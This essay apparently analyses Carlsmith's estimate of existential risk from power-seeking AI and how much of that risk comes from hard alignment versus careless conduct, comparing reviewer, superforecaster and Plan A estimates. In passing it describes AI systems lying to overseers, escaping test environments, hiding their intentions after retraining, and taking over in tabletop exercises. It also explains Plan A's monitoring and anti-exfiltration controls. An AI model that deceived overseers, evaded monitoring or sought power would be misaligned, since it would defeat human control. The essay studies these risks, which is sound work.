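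Carlsmith's chapter on deployment is mostly about the gains and losses from deploying a system. A company might keep the profit from a risky system while everyone shares the harm, much as carbon emitters do not bear most of the damage they cause. The comparison is imperfect because executives would also suffer in an AI catastrophe. But each deployment may add only a little to the risk, so each company can consider its own contribution acceptable while the total keeps growing.

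Competition may also push careful developers to cut corners to stay ahead, because time spent on alignment is time not spent on making systems more capable. Their rivals then have a reason to cut corners too, which increases the pressure on everyone. Developers who never cared much about safety may move faster than the others and end up owning the most powerful systems. The more organisations that can build APS systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be overconfident or reckless.

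Carlsmith illustrates how strong the temptation might be by imagining scientists who breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and win elections for people in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power given a good opportunity. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic begins, a politician wants to win a senate race, and a government worries about its military rivals. Some people would surely use the chimpanzees despite knowing the danger, and those who refused would fall behind.

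None of this makes recklessness inevitable. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also gain from being first to market, but that market forces, regulation and liability seem to have prevented a race to the bottom on safety. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and even more in cancelled orders. A trillion-dollar failure would be a disaster for almost any developer, which is one reason he leaves a 35% chance that this premise is false. His other reasons are that people may respond well to earlier, smaller failures, and that the systems may be too limited to do so much damage. In favor of the premise, he cites the number of actors, their varying levels of caution and his pessimism about international coordination.

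If the difficulty premise is true, most of these considerations are about conduct. But the 65% also includes cases in which systems fool careful people, so it is not the probability that people behave badly.

### Correcting failures in time

A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. The world could recover from that, so the disempowerment premise depends largely on whether people notice and stop misbehaving systems before the damage becomes permanent. Carlsmith calls this correction. He expected early "warning shots", in which people catch relatively weak systems lying to them, breaking out of test environments or taking resources without permission.

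Carlsmith gave three reasons why warning shots might not be enough. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Second, warning shots may become rarer as systems become more capable, because a system that plans better is less likely to try something that will get it caught. This could make people think they had solved the problem. Third, some actors may understand the danger and carry on anyway, for profit or military advantage.

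Only the last of these is clearly institutional. A government might respond to a warning shot with care, closing laboratories, funding research and ordering every developer to retrain its models, and still fail to correct the problem because the retraining had only taught the models to hide their intentions.

Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of warnings that did not lead to a solution. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. But he also gives examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, probably too much, and people have mostly refrained from cloning humans. A frightening enough AI failure might lead to bans that seem politically impossible today.

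The time available for correction is also partly a technical matter. If AI systems automate AI research and capabilities rise very quickly, there will be less time between the first warning and the point of no return. However, developers have some choice over how fast to go. The alignment tax is similarly mixed, because its size is a technical fact but whether developers accept it depends on competition and law.

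Conduct affects the difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment premises, so estimating Carlsmith's residual risk would require new values for all three under a stated level of care. If careful effort lowered each of these three probabilities by a quarter, for example, the total would fall by more than half, from 5.1% to about 2.2%.

Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true. Careful developers would make the difficulty premise false mostly in worlds where alignment is fairly manageable. The worlds where it was still true would tend to have harder technical problems, so care might achieve less at the later steps. Carlsmith warned of a related mistake, in which people don't fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true and so treat the steps as more independent than they are.

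The report's appendix has a shorter version with three premises. It assigns 65% to possibility, 35% to difficulty, and 20% to a single premise covering everything from deployment to catastrophe, which again gives a total of about 5%. The shorter version may help to check whether the number of steps has distorted the result, but it makes conduct even harder to separate from the other factors.

### Deploying a system known to be dangerous

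Carlsmith's argument concerns power-seeking that the designers did not intend. In a footnote, he considers designers who think their system is somewhat or even highly likely to seek power, do not want it to, and deploy it anyway. He counts the resulting power-seeking as "unintended", but admits that this choice "isn't particularly principled".

The choice makes sense for an estimate of overall risk. People who release such a system for profit accept the chance that it will take over the world, but they do not want it to. If Carlsmith had counted the takeover as intended, his 5% would have excluded disasters caused by extreme recklessness. One MIRI respondent to Bensinger's survey made a similar choice about deployers who do not care what happens.

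The footnote, though, makes it harder to separate the two kinds of failure. It groups the company that released its model despite the testers' warnings with the company whose model had a danger no test could have revealed. Both companies released systems that sought power against the companies' wishes, so both count as cases of misalignment. Someone who reads Carlsmith's total as the probability that alignment is too hard will count recklessness as technical difficulty.

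Carlsmith also did not think it would be rare for people to deploy such systems knowingly. He considered it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious actors will be well aware that existing systems would seek power in some realistic circumstances, and that people will use them anyway.

### Carlsmith's later distinction

Four years later, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith divided the problem differently, separating the technical facts (the "problem profile") from civilisation's ability to cope with them (its "competence profile"). The technical facts include which kinds of training lead systems to scheme by default, which errors in a training signal cause which kinds of misalignment, and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable to humans.

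The new distinction is cleaner in that last example. What developers give up to keep reasoning readable belongs to the problem profile, and whether they accept that loss belongs to the competence profile. In the six-premise argument, both affect whether misaligned systems are "attractive to deploy", so both go into the same 40% estimate.

The essay also describes knowing deployment better. Carlsmith compares a developer's "capability frontier" (the most powerful systems it has built or deployed) with its "safety range" (the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely). Danger begins when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. A developer that doesn't realise this has happened has failed at risk evaluation, while one that knows and continues has failed at capability restraint. The 2021 footnote grouped these two developers together.

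Competence includes safety progress as well as care, so a careful civilisation would still count as incompetent for a given problem profile if its scientists never found a good method. Separating technical from institutional failure therefore requires two competence profiles, one for civilisation as it is likely to behave and one for a careful civilisation.

In his footnotes, Carlsmith identifies other places where the categories blur. Risk evaluation overlaps with safety progress, since making a system safe and finding out whether it is safe are closely related tasks. His simple model also leaves out developers who could build a system safely but choose an unsafe method. And treating difficulty as a single scale hides that the benefit of care depends on the strategy chosen. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, might succeed on one set of problems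 and fail on another that is no harder overall.

The essay gives no probabilities, so it improves the categories but does not divide the 2021 estimate between them. Carlsmith came closer to judging the balance between difficulty and conduct in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, one of the companies whose technology he was assessing. He put the probability that such technology destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. He added that no company had a plan for building superintelligence that would reduce the risk to a level "a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept". His solution in principle was for everyone to hold off on building superintelligence until researchers understand far better how to do so safely.

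This suggests he thinks restraint could remove much of the danger. How much of that danger counts as excess risk depends on whether researchers could finish the work in the time that the assumed level of care allows.

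## On which premises did Carlsmith's reviewers disagree?

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters, computer scientists and others to review Carlsmith's argument and assign their own probabilities to its premises. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews and a table of the answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The highest overall estimate is several million times the lowest.

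| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
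| Carlsmith, for reference | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
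| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

(Carlsmith's own headings for possibility and power-seeking are "timelines" and "high-impact failures". Soares answered the shorter version of the argument, with three premises, so most of his row is blank.)

The reviewers largely agreed about incentives. Ten of the eleven who gave a figure put the premise's probability between 50% and 90%. They agreed far less about difficulty, with estimates from 0.1% to 80%, and disempowerment, with estimates from 0.5% to 95%. Thorstad gave the lowest estimate for both. He doubted that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and his paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to the mathematical results meant to prove that they would. Without him and the second anonymous reviewer, the estimates still range from 15% to 80% for difficulty and from 20% to 95% for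 disempowerment.

Some reviewers reached similar totals for different reasons. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both gave totals near half a percent. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and gave the difficulty premise 15%. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for that premise but expected people to bring misbehaving systems back under control. The first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, put difficulty at 80%, higher than Kokotajlo did, but gave a total of only 2% because they were optimistic that warning shots and feedback would prevent failures on the scale of a trillion dollars.

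Wallace's estimate is only 2% mostly because he doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. If they were certain to be feasible by then, his other answers would imply about 17%, roughly double Carlsmith's figure on the same assumption.

One funder chose the twelve reviewers, and they are not a sample of any field, so there is little point in averaging the columns. (A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, declined to publish.) The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's report before answering. Four of them gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Aschenbrenner repeated his figures on three consecutive premises. They may have found those figures reasonable, but some of the agreement on incentives could be due to anchoring.

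### Comparing two reviewers premise by premise

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 43.6%, about 84 times Aschenbrenner's 0.52%. Dividing Kokotajlo's answer on each premise by Aschenbrenner's splits this difference into six ratios, but because the ratios multiply, it is hard to say what share of the difference each one contributes.

Logarithms solve this by turning multiplication into addition. If k₁ to k₆ are Kokotajlo's probabilities and a₁ to a₆ are Aschenbrenner's, then

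log(k₁k₂…k₆ / a₁a₂…a₆) = log(k₁/a₁) + log(k₂/a₂) + … + log(k₆/a₆).

The shares are the same in any logarithm base, but base 2 is convenient because the logarithm is then the number of doublings. A ratio of 8 is three doublings, and a ratio of 84 is about 6.4.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Doublings | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 77% | 25% | 3.08 | 1.62 | 25% |
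| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.88 | 0.91 | 14% |
| Power-seeking | 90% | 65% | 1.38 | 0.47 | 7% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 2.25 | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 0.97 | 15% |
| Product | 43.6% | 0.52% | 84 | 6.39 | 100% |

The premises on possibility, incentives and catastrophe account for 43% of the gap. They concern neither how hard alignment is nor how carefully people work, so even a perfect method of separating technical from institutional failure would not address that part of the disagreement. The other 57% comes from premises that mix technical and institutional failure, mostly the one on disempowerment.

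Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo gave quite different reasons for their views on that premise. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, compared a misaligned AI system to China or Amazon, powerful agents whose aims differ from other people's but whose competitors keep them in check. He expected humans to have plenty of other AI to use against a rogue system, including narrow programs for cyber-defence. He thought governments could also intercept its supply of chips or destroy its data centres with missiles. In his view, the case for doom needs a more specific scenario, such as one system suddenly becoming far more capable than all others, or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years. Kokotajlo saw many ways in which useful warning shots might never come, and doubted that civilisation would respond adequately if they did.

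Carlsmith replied to Aschenbrenner that competition among AI systems would not necessarily keep humans in power. Humans compete with one another and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees are still at our mercy. He also questioned whether people could get one misaligned system to fight another, since anyone who could control its behaviour that well would be most of the way to aligning it. The systems could also fail together without conspiring, because if nobody has worked out how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

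The disempowerment premise involves both technical and institutional failure, because how well the world responds to trouble depends on whether people have aligned systems that can compete with the misaligned ones. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect disagreement about technical difficulty, which the argument addresses two premises earlier.

We also can't tell from the shares which disagreement a reviewer considers important. Aschenbrenner named correction and catastrophe as his two main differences with Carlsmith. Their largest difference by ratio, however, is on possibility, where Carlsmith's figure is 2.6 times Aschenbrenner's, compared with 2 times on disempowerment and 1.9 times on catastrophe. Carlsmith hardly argues for the possibility figure in the report, so reviewers had less to dispute there.

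Kokotajlo's own total was 65%, higher than the 43.6% product of his premise probabilities. In a comment on Carlsmith's collection of reviews, he explained that he thought multiplying many stages tends to give too low an answer. The logarithmic comparison covers only the product, so it does not show which premises, if any, account for the extra factor of 1.5.

### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have a group of them review Carlsmith's argument. They first made forecasts alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgements. A final round of updates followed in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares the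 medians of the final forecasts with his original numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith relative to superforecasters, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | −0.30 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −0.17 |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% | −0.54 |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% | +1.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | +3.00 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | +1.25 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | +4.62 |

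The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on each of the first three premises, including incentives and difficulty. Their probabilities for those premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. Yet their total estimate was 1%, against his 5%. The whole gap comes from the last three premises, where the probabilities multiply to 0.5% for them and about 25% for him, including an eightfold difference on disempowerment alone.

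The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that aligned systems would be much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones. Their totals were lower because they thought it far less likely that this would lead to a trillion dollars of damage, or that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human control. Their medians alone don't show whether they were relying on good conduct or on the limits of what misaligned systems could do.

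The forecasters' 40% on the catastrophe premise adds to the gap, but Carlsmith considered that premise largely a matter of ethics and was not inclined to defer to them on it. Using his 95% instead would raise the product of their probabilities only to about 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% for all six together. Both figures can be right, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and these medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The separate medians don't show that two of the three people are each quite confident of one premise, though not the same one.

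Some superforecasters may also have estimated the total directly instead of multiplying the premise probabilities. Either way, the doublings in the table explain a 25-fold gap between the products, but the stated totals differ only fivefold.

The group gave a higher figure when asked a broader question. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Much of the increase presumably comes from that assumption and the extra 130 years. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith noted that the two estimates can be consistent because AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

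Ambiguous definitions affected other premises too. One superforecaster gave two forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them because they were distorting the median. Open Philanthropy had warned the earlier reviewers that the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only a loose sense of their views. Two people whose estimates for one of these premises differ by a factor of two may be interpreting the claim differently.

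Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little after seeing the superforecasters' results. He was not persuaded by their written arguments, was unsure how far a good forecasting record carries over to questions about the distant future, and already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk smaller than he did. He conceded that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower ones ought to reduce it. He also admitted that forecasters may be better than others at weighing familiar considerations, and that this skill might not show in their written reasons.

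### Does a chain of premises give too low an answer?

Several critics thought Carlsmith's method had itself lowered his estimate. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the most detailed case, arguing that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability because they like to look reasonably uncertain. If they give each of n premises about 50%, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, so six premises yield about 1.6% and three yield 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures, and worried that it mostly reflected this habit.

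Soares, who works at MIRI, accepted that people can multiply conditional probabilities correctly. But he argued that if the first few surprising premises all turn out to be true, they probably share a cause that also tends to make the later ones true. The later probabilities should then be very high, and few people are willing to assign 95% to three premises in a row.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this, and in an appendix he restates the argument as a case for survival, which he puts at 95%. Soares thought this did not help, because in that version humanity survives if any one of several things goes right, so each added premise raises the chance of survival. He suggested trying a case in which survival needs several things at once, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Probabilities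 of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers were not his own, but they show how much the estimate depends on whether survival or catastrophe is treated as the outcome that needs several conditions to hold.

Carlsmith replied that some claims really do have many parts, and that the probabilities of those parts should be multiplied. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. In his view, the skill lies in dividing an argument into its natural parts and making any common cause a separate premise. He also doubted that survival needs everything on Soares's list, since humanity might get through with less than 20 years to prepare. Replying to another critic of the method, Carlsmith predicted that most people who rejected his total would also reject his premises, rather than object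 only to the multiplication.

The reviewers' numbers mostly support this. Soares gave the three premises of the shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for all six premises multiply to 69%. Splitting the argument into more steps thus lowered his estimate by about a tenth, but even the lower figure is more than 13 times Carlsmith's. Kokotajlo's adjustment for the method raised his total by half, but his unadjusted total was already more than eight times Carlsmith's.

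However, this check can't detect a bias within each answer. If reluctance to seem overconfident led Carlsmith to write 40% where he should have written 80%, the result would look like an ordinary disagreement about that premise. The logarithmic comparison also gives little weight to the difference between 95% and 99% on a premise, although the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step is five times as large at 95% as at 99%.

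A commenter with forecasting experience defended breaking questions down into steps. The commenter said that good forecasters often do this, though rarely with as many as six steps, and that in geopolitics it tends to correct people's habit of overestimating the chance of dramatic events. The two sides disagree about whether the same habit affects forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose own total was 30%, made the slightly different complaint that forecasters should be asking how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely, and how probable that state was. Board-game players often think in a similar way about "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. Humanity's equivalent might be a state in which the major developers are slowing down, safe AI is policing dangerous AI, and a great deal of alignment research is under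 way.

Lifland thought that Carlsmith's chain of premises encourages readers to consider whether a particular system or group of systems will disempower humanity. They would then be likely to overlook how many developers there may be, and that every one of them must refrain from deploying a dangerous system, and so would underestimate a largely institutional danger. Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers matters, but thought that "win conditions" would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that the wider question was harder, but maintained that forecasters could ask which states would be stable without asking which would be ideal.

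A chain also leaves out catastrophes in which one of its premises is false. Carlsmith mentioned cases where alignment is easy but people "mess up anyway", which are almost purely institutional failures. The difficulty premise excludes them because it requires aligned systems to be much harder to build than misaligned ones. He did not think that such cases, together with those in which incentives are weak, made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, but they could still include a good deal of institutional failure that the premises don't cover.

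### How hard does alignment have to be?

Soares gave the difficulty premise 95% because he thought alignment would be too hard to finish in the time between the first team getting a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying one. A longer interval would require coordination across the whole of civilisation, which he did not think humanity could achieve. He did not think alignment was close to impossible, or expect it to be harder than every technical problem that people have solved before.

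Soares expected the final stage of AI development to resemble *Catch-22*, a war story in which everyone fumbles, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, in which people carry out a clear purpose with honour. In one of his examples, developers find their system planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer appear. Safety researchers warn that the retraining has probably removed only the visible signs, but the developers go ahead anyway. In another, a government is already using a copy of an unsafe system recklessly, so the developers decide that releasing it themselves is the smaller risk.

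He also doubted that warning shots would help. He thought an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so there might be no survivable disaster to learn from. Even if there were one, he expected people not to act on its lessons. He called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks. He predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although only a handful of academics were defending it, whereas AI would have enormous business interests behind it.

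Carlsmith found the comparison with virus research fairly compelling but was more hopeful overall. He thought a literal plan to kill everyone would cause much more alarm at a leading company than Soares imagined. He also thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Incompetence can also lead to too much caution, as when people turn against a new technology after a small accident. Finally, he expected developers to have years of experience with relevant systems before the most dangerous ones arrived, so alignment research would improve in the meantime.

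The two men therefore disagreed about how the world would respond to the problem, although the premise they were discussing was about how hard the problem is. If Soares is right about the response, even a moderately hard problem would probably lead to failure, so we can infer little from his 95% on difficulty about how much risk would remain with careful effort. He said he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070, which suggests he thought more time would help, but he did not say how much.

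A low opinion of civilisation's competence could raise a reviewer's figures for difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment. The logarithmic comparison would then spread a single disagreement across three premises. Carlsmith named general incompetence as one of the most likely common causes. He added that how hard alignment is and how well civilisation responds seem largely independent, although a person's beliefs about them may be correlated, for instance because the person trusts Yudkowsky on both. None of the six premises covers either question separately.

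## How far do estimates fall when careful effort is assumed?

Besides sorting premises, a forecaster can estimate the probability of the same catastrophe twice, first assuming little effort to prevent it and then assuming a great deal. Few people have published such pairs of estimates, and those who have chose different catastrophes and different kinds of effort. To isolate the effect of effort, we need both estimates to come from the same person and concern the same outcome, with only the effort changed.

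The levels of effort that the two numbers assume also matter. Let L be the probability of catastrophe if people make little or no special effort to avoid it. P is still the overall probability, given the effort the forecaster expects, and R is the residual risk with careful effort. L − P is then the risk that people will probably remove anyway, and only P − R is excess risk. A forecaster who gives only L and P has estimated how much the expected effort will reduce the risk, but not how much further a careful civilisation could reduce it.

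### Christiano's estimates with and without effort

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Systems that humans build accounted for 15 points of this, leaving seven for systems that AIs build later, once human intellectual work is basically obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, so more than half of that risk came from something other than takeover.

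In a later discussion he added that the chance of takeover might be 50% with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with his 22% for realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying the 50% was closer to his view of takeover by systems built by humans. It should therefore be compared with his 15% for that outcome, because the 22% covers a broader one. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover quite likely, perhaps 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first.

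Christiano's world without policy effort still contains a good deal of ordinary care. He thought companies might solve the problem simply because they wanted to make a good product, or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned. He also assumed that developers would sell AI to police forces and armies, which would use it to enforce existing laws, but that governments wouldn't pass many new laws against AI. (He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption.)

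The 35-point fall is L − P, the risk that Christiano expected people to remove. He gave no figure for a world more careful than the one he expected, so we don't know his R. Excess risk can't be larger than P, so for systems built by humans it lies between zero and 15 points. He evidently thought effort mattered a great deal, but his excess risk is fairly small even at the top of that range, because he expected people to make much of the useful effort.

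His two numbers also say something about the difficulty of the problem. He gave about even odds that systems built by humans would not take over even without policy effort. Assume that effort never causes a takeover that would not otherwise have happened. Then

P(takeover with realistic effort | takeover without effort) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30.

If alignment is hard enough that companies left to themselves would fail, realistic efforts also fail in about three cases out of ten. This agrees with Christiano's remark in the same discussion that someone confident the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities.

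Christiano was replying to someone who had given 95%, and he at first compared this with his own 50%. But the 95% was conditional on something different, that whatever policies and voluntary measures people tried turned out to be insufficient for the actual danger. In that case catastrophe follows almost by definition, and the other 5% is luck. A forecaster who accepts the 95% could have nearly any overall estimate. If there is a 20% chance that the measures are insufficient, and catastrophe happens only in that case, the overall estimate is 19%. If the chance is 80%, it is 76%. The two men may have disagreed a lot about AI risk, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers.

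### What Plan A assumes

Most estimates that assume careful effort describe that effort only in a phrase, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes it year by year. Its authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave two of the three highest totals among Carlsmith's reviewers. They present the scenario as a recommendation, called Plan A, rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

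Kokotajlo described the alternatives in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded the same month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the US spends its lead over China on safety, which buys a few months at most. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to extend that lead, and Plan S stops all development of new AI. Each plan involves a different level of effort, and a forecaster could estimate the probability of catastrophe under each of the five.

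Plan A depends on an agreement that works even if each government expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the steps. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories can make them. They then look for the existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide easily, and sales records lead to many of the others. Plan A estimates that the search would find 98.5% of them. All these chips go into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The equipment for these checks would take a year or two to get ready. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress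 keeps accelerating.

Development stops for about six months in 2029 while the monitoring starts up. After that, both countries allow more capable systems at the same rate, and developers publish everything that happens in the data centres where they train these systems. Development stops again in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts.

Nobody has to trust these systems at first, because AIs from other companies watch everything they do, and people train further AIs to look for ways around the monitoring. The data centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Meanwhile, researchers retrain the systems, study their reasoning and, if necessary, redesign them until they are honest enough to work on alignment. Vast numbers of them then look for alignment methods that would also work for superintelligence. If they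 find none, the pause can continue.

This level of effort is hard to compare with the one in Bensinger's survey. His hypothetical has ten thousand researchers working for 200 years, or two million researcher-years. Astral Codex Ten describes tens of billions of researcher-years under Plan A, thousands of times as many. But Bensinger's researchers are human, and they finish before anyone builds AGI. Plan A's are mostly AI systems that may not be fully aligned when they start, and they work under a treaty that may not last.

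Plan A is not as slow as possible because its authors expect any agreement to weaken with time. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, a nuclear treaty between the US and Russia that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous systems cheaper to train, until a project could be small enough to hide. So although the pause has no formal end, in practice Plan A's careful effort has to succeed within a decade or two.

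Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A, considers the plan reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, since verification and strong transparency would help a lot on their own (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). If he is right, risk should fall fairly steadily as effort rises. The obvious way to show this would be to publish a probability of catastrophe for each plan, which the authors have not done.

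### Kokotajlo's two outcomes

In the interview, Kokotajlo said that under current conditions AI systems will more likely than not turn on us. According to the summary 80,000 Hours published with the interview, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

We can't calculate Kokotajlo's excess risk without a figure for total catastrophe under racing. His figure of over 50% is for losing control of AI systems, so subtracting 15%, his figure for total catastrophe under Plan A, doesn't show that Plan A would remove at least 35 points of risk. AI systems could escape human control without causing a total catastrophe, and a total catastrophe could happen while humans remain in control, for instance through a world war. Suppose his figure for losing control were 60%, and only half of those cases were total catastrophes. Racing would then carry a 30% risk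 of total catastrophe through loss of control, and Plan A would halve it. If racing also made a catastrophic war likely, the reduction would be larger.

The 15% also seems to include more than residual risk. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system in the mistaken belief that it is safe, especially in the early years, when they have little experience. That failure could be technical or institutional, depending on whether better regulators would have spotted the danger. He thinks the second most likely failure is that the agreement breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, and the race starts again. The careful effort would then have stopped, so if the 15% covers both failures, as it presumably does, his estimate of the risk in a world where everyone keeps to the plan and carries it out well must be lower.

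His team has also tested such situations in about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most began a few months before AI research became automated, and by the end misaligned AIs could usually take over easily because humans had put them in charge of so much. In about ten exercises, the US and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. Even so, roughly two of them ended in takeover after governments restricted computing power without making research transparent. Alignment made little progress for several years, then a new administration removed the restrictions and raced ahead. This is some evidence against Greenblatt's hope that a partial version of the plan would do nearly as well, although he calls the missing part essential.

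The role-playing exercises may show how people behave under pressure. In one game, the AIs at several companies warned that they could not safely align the next generation, and the people playing the chief executives ordered the AIs to go faster. The exercises can't show how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

A low risk under Plan A would not make Kokotajlo's overall estimate low, because he doesn't expect governments to follow it. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Let q be that chance, and suppose for illustration that the risk of total catastrophe is 60% without the plan and 15% with it. Then

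P = 0.15q + 0.60(1 − q),

which is about 58% if q is 5% and 51% if q is 20%. Excess risk is 43 points in the first case and 36 in the second. Making the plan four times as likely lowers the overall risk by only seven points, because it would still probably not happen. Kokotajlo's own all-things-considered view is that people will not solve these problems in time, although he thinks they probably could if they carried out Plan A really well.

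### A fall from 50% to 5%

The steepest fall comes from a commenter in an online debate among alignment researchers. The commenter guessed that the risk of takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if people did huge amounts of fairly ordinary machine-learning research very well and at the right time. By "ordinary" the commenter meant experiments that need no deep theoretical understanding of AI, many of them on powerful systems that did not yet exist. This is the only estimate here that comes close to giving both R and P − R for one outcome, because both numbers are about takeover and the second assumes a high level of effort; R would be 5% and P − R would be 45 points.

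Even this requires an assumption about the 50%. It could be the risk if nobody does the research, or the risk given the amount of research companies will probably do. The 45 points are the excess risk only in the second case. In the first case, some of the reduction would happen anyway, as with Christiano's 35 points.

Another participant in the debate thought the risk couldn't fall by nine-tenths, because the research methods would tend to work or fail together. This objection is easy to put into numbers. Imagine three methods, each of which would prevent half of all takeovers. If they succeed or fail independently, the remaining risk is

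50% × ½ × ½ × ½ = 6.25%,

close to the commenter's figure. If all three work in the same half of cases and fail in the other half, the second and third add nothing and the risk is still 25%. They might well fail together if, for example, each relied on telling an honest system from a deceptive one and nobody could do so. The commenter had offered the two figures only as a guess, and had said that the total reduction in risk was unclear.

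The same critic expected much of the danger to come from mistakes in controlling the AI systems that do the research. This is a weaker objection to the 5%, because that estimate assumes people do the work very well. It would be a good reason for a higher P, and it would also raise R if even very careful people could not avoid such mistakes.

### Do forecasters differ more in the residual or in the excess?

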